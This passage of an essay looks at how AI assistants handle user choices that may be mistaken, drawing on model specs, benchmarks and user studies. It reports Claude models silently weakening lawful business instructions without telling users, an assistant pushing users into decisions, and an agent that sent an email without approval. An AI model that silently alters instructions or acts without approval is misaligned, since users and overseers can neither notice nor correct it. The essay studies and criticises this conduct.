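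OpenAI updated its rules, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company, which calls faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". The company treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of that intent. This is close to the Boltzmann model, in which a choice is good but imperfect evidence of what a person wants.

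However, OpenAI also expects some errors that the Boltzmann model can't represent. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. OpenAI wants its models to consider how the user would respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully, and to raise such points when appropriate. But they should not treat a prediction of what the user would conclude as "a decision the user has already made". In the notation of Ludwig and colleagues, the model may use its estimate of D* to decide what to say, but should still act on D.

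The two companies would therefore handle most contested choices in much the same way, by informing or asking the user and then complying. OpenAI explained part of its reasoning earlier, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. It argues there that if its models decided which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, the company would be ruling on morality at a very broad level. A similar argument could apply to a company's view of what is good for a smoker.

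These rules settle fewer cases than they seem to. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is an easy case because most people would welcome a warning. It is harder to decide how often an assistant should mention quitting to a woman who orders cigarettes every week, since a useful reminder can become a nuisance by the tenth order.

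### How often models change what users asked for

Training doesn't always produce the behavior a company describes, as Askell and colleagues admit. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) gave each of 15 models 145 lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms the user had already negotiated, and counted how often the model weakened or altered the instruction without telling the user. Claude Opus 5.5 did this for 43% of the instructions and Claude Fable 5.2 for 30%, while the other 13 models averaged 6%. In finance and wealth management, the rate was 65% for the two Claude models together and 6.5% for the rest.

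A silent change overrides the user's choice, and it is worse than an open refusal because a user who doesn't notice it can't object or correct the assistant's mistake. It also conflicts with Anthropic's published rule that Claude should voice its concerns and then do as the user wishes. When AlShikh challenged Claude about 65 of these changes, Claude acknowledged in 75% of cases that it had substituted its own judgment.

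The test doesn't show which error model, if any, explains the changes. A milder payment clause or staff policy might protect a customer or an employee, so Claude may have been weighing their interests rather than correcting the user's mistake. We can't infer from this that Claude would remove cigarettes from a shopping order without telling the user.

An older test, *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), measured whether assistants support people's ability to run their own lives. One AI model wrote 500 user messages for each of six kinds of behavior, and another scored the replies of 20 assistants. An assistant that lost no points on any reply would score 100%.

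| Behavior | What the messages tested | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Whether the assistant asks for crucial information that the user left out | 12.8% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Whether it accepts an unusual value instead of steering the user toward a conventional one | 41.6% |
| Correct misinformation | Whether it points out a false statement without a request to do so | 30.7% |
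| Defer important decisions | Whether it leaves a major life decision to the user | 38.7% |
| Encourage learning | Whether it guides a student who has asked not to be told the answer | 30.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Whether it declines to act as, for example, a partner or financial advisor | 37.2% |

The value manipulation test comes closest to a contested choice. The simulated users cared about something odd, such as palindromic numbers, and faced a decision where following that value meant giving up something conventional, such as money. Anthropic's models supported users best overall but scored lowest on this test, at 23%, compared with 56% for Meta's. This fits AlShikh's finding that Claude models are more likely than others to put their own judgment first, although the two tests used different models and very different requests.

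The low score for clarifying questions matters because asking is one of the easiest ways to handle a contested choice. An assistant that rarely asks has to guess which error model applies.

The scores also reflect the researchers' own views about what helps people. In the tests of important decisions, users asked the assistant to decide and gave reasons, such as stress, and the assistant lost points if it agreed to. A resource-rational user might sensibly hand over a decision that is wearing them out. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users would prefer assistants that score lower. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the assistants people use now.

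### Whether AI advice corrects mistakes

In August 2025 the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company that applies psychology to public policy, tested whether advice from an AI model reduces four well-known biases (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). The team randomly assigned 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States to four groups. One group had no AI, another could choose to consult it, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to consult the AI, but the researchers had told it to encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

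In the sunk cost scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned that the local library was offering a better room for free. Some had paid a nonrefundable $300 fee. Others had paid a $30 deposit and still owed $270. Without AI, the share who kept the hotel was 29 percentage points higher among those who had paid the full $300.

The table compares the people who had no AI with those who had to consult the ordinary version.

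| Bias | What the researchers measured | No AI | Had to consult AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Increase in the share keeping the hotel when they had paid $300 instead of $30 | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Increase in the share of taxi drivers abandoning the more reliable route after one unlucky trip | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | Increase in the median guess of daily US births after seeing the number 50,000 instead of 100 | 24,000 | 2,000 |
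| Decoy effect | Whether adding a clearly inferior magazine subscription drew people to a similar, better one | No | Yes |

The AI therefore reduced three of the biases and made the fourth worse. Without the inferior subscription, the AI sometimes warned that the expensive option was a pricing trick and pushed people toward the cheap one. When the inferior subscription was included, the AI could identify it as a decoy and still recommend the expensive option because it compared so well with the decoy. BIT concludes that AI can slow hasty decisions but may also supply "a specious rationale for an unsound choice". An AI could give a smoker who wrongly believes that cigarettes help her work an equally plausible argument for smoking.

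The 29-point gap in the hotel result may also overstate the sunk cost effect, much as the aircraft scenarios did. People who had paid $300 owed nothing more, while those who had paid $30 would have to pay another $270 to use the hotel. Someone who slightly preferred the hotel, perhaps to avoid telling everyone about a new venue, could reasonably keep it in the first case and give it up in the second. The AI's advice that the library was better may have reduced the gap partly by weakening that preference.

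Only 70% of participants who had to consult the ordinary AI finished, compared with 94% of those without AI. These dropouts may explain some of the drop in the gap between the two hotel versions from 29 to 16 points, but probably not all of it. If the AI had changed nobody's choice, the gap among the 30% who left would have had to be about 59 points.

Encouraging people to reflect did not significantly reduce the sunk cost effect, although direct advice did. So if an assistant relies on reflective endorsement, a few prompts may not be enough to produce a considered view. But people may follow direct advice without understanding it. Participants were later asked, without AI, whether they would still see a badly reviewed film after buying a ticket, and those who had used AI earlier showed about as large a sunk cost effect as those who hadn't. An assistant that talks the woman out of paying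 for one failing project may therefore have to do it again for the next.

### When users ask the assistant to decide

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used privacy-preserving software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases of all three were rare, and even the most common, those involving false beliefs, made up fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

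Some users treated Claude as an authority and asked its permission for basic decisions, including financial ones. In other conversations, Claude called people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship without asking what the user valued. It also wrote complete romantic messages and told users when to send them. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, and a recurring complaint was "it wasn't me".

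In these cases the assistant may still replace the user's judgment with its own, even though it isn't overriding a choice. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their values for themselves, so even a well-meaning assistant can do harm by supplying them. If a user asks whether they are allowed to buy something, a yes or no answer reveals nothing about what they want. Most of the study measures only the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a user valued or what they did afterwards.

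The study also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm. A company that read those ratings with the Boltzmann model would conclude that users value being told what to think and do, and would train its assistant to do it more. The regrets suggest that some users would reject that preference, but Sharma and colleagues leave open the possibility that many people have a lasting wish to defer to someone else. They also found that a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave a higher score to the reply that left the user less in control.

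### When the assistant acts instead of advising

Personal agents released in 2026 can send messages and make bookings for their users. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026), published on a website that collects AI failures, describes one such agent, Instinct. The investor Katie Jacobs Stanton said it had sent an email on her behalf without approval. The email was innocuous, but an agent that misjudged the man with the late report could send his manager an unfinished draft.

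A wrong error model does much more harm when the assistant acts on it than when the assistant only asks the user to confirm. In the earlier example, mistakenly canceling the smoker's order does her 110 times as much harm as mistakenly asking her to confirm it.

An agent's actions can also distort what it learns. Suppose it reorders the smoker's cigarettes every week, and she cancels only twice in a year. If it counts the 50 orders and 2 cancellations as her choices, the Boltzmann model with α = 1 implies that she values an order 3.2 units more than going without. But she may have thought about the order only the two times she canceled it. She has mostly left a default alone, like the warehouse worker who stayed at a 3% savings rate. The agent should therefore record which orders she chose herself.

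*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Dawn, which observes a person's computer use and looks for motives that would explain it. The paper notes that the same observation can support different conclusions. Someone who spends the day on small administrative tasks may be taking on too much if they also volunteer for extra work, or procrastinating if they have several urgent tasks unfinished.

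Dawn infers people's motives and proposes actions based on them. Twelve people let it observe them for at least four days. Across 35 tasks, its proposals were rated better than a comparison agent's at meeting people's underlying needs, and about as useful immediately. In a separate evaluation, Zhao and colleagues found that the motives Dawn inferred were deeper than those from an existing method but somewhat less accurate, scoring 1.30 against 1.72 on a scale from −3 to 3. Dawn only proposed these actions. An agent that carried them out would need more confidence in its explanation, because if it mistook a sensible delay for procrastination, it could fill someone's calendar with work they had good reason to postpone.

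People seem to draw a similar line between help and action. In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025), 305 people responded to assistants in 23 everyday scenarios. They broadly accepted mild steering but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own. In a companion study of 272 people, *From Whether to How Much* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025), participants most often chose to delegate part of a task. An agent could follow this preference by filling a shopping basket or drafting an email, then leaving the user to approve the result.

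However, companies shouldn't rely on complaints to learn when an agent has gone too far. The 305 participants resisted fully autonomous actions but did not always see them as reducing their autonomy. Users also can't object to actions they never notice, such as an altered instruction or a cigarette order that never went through.
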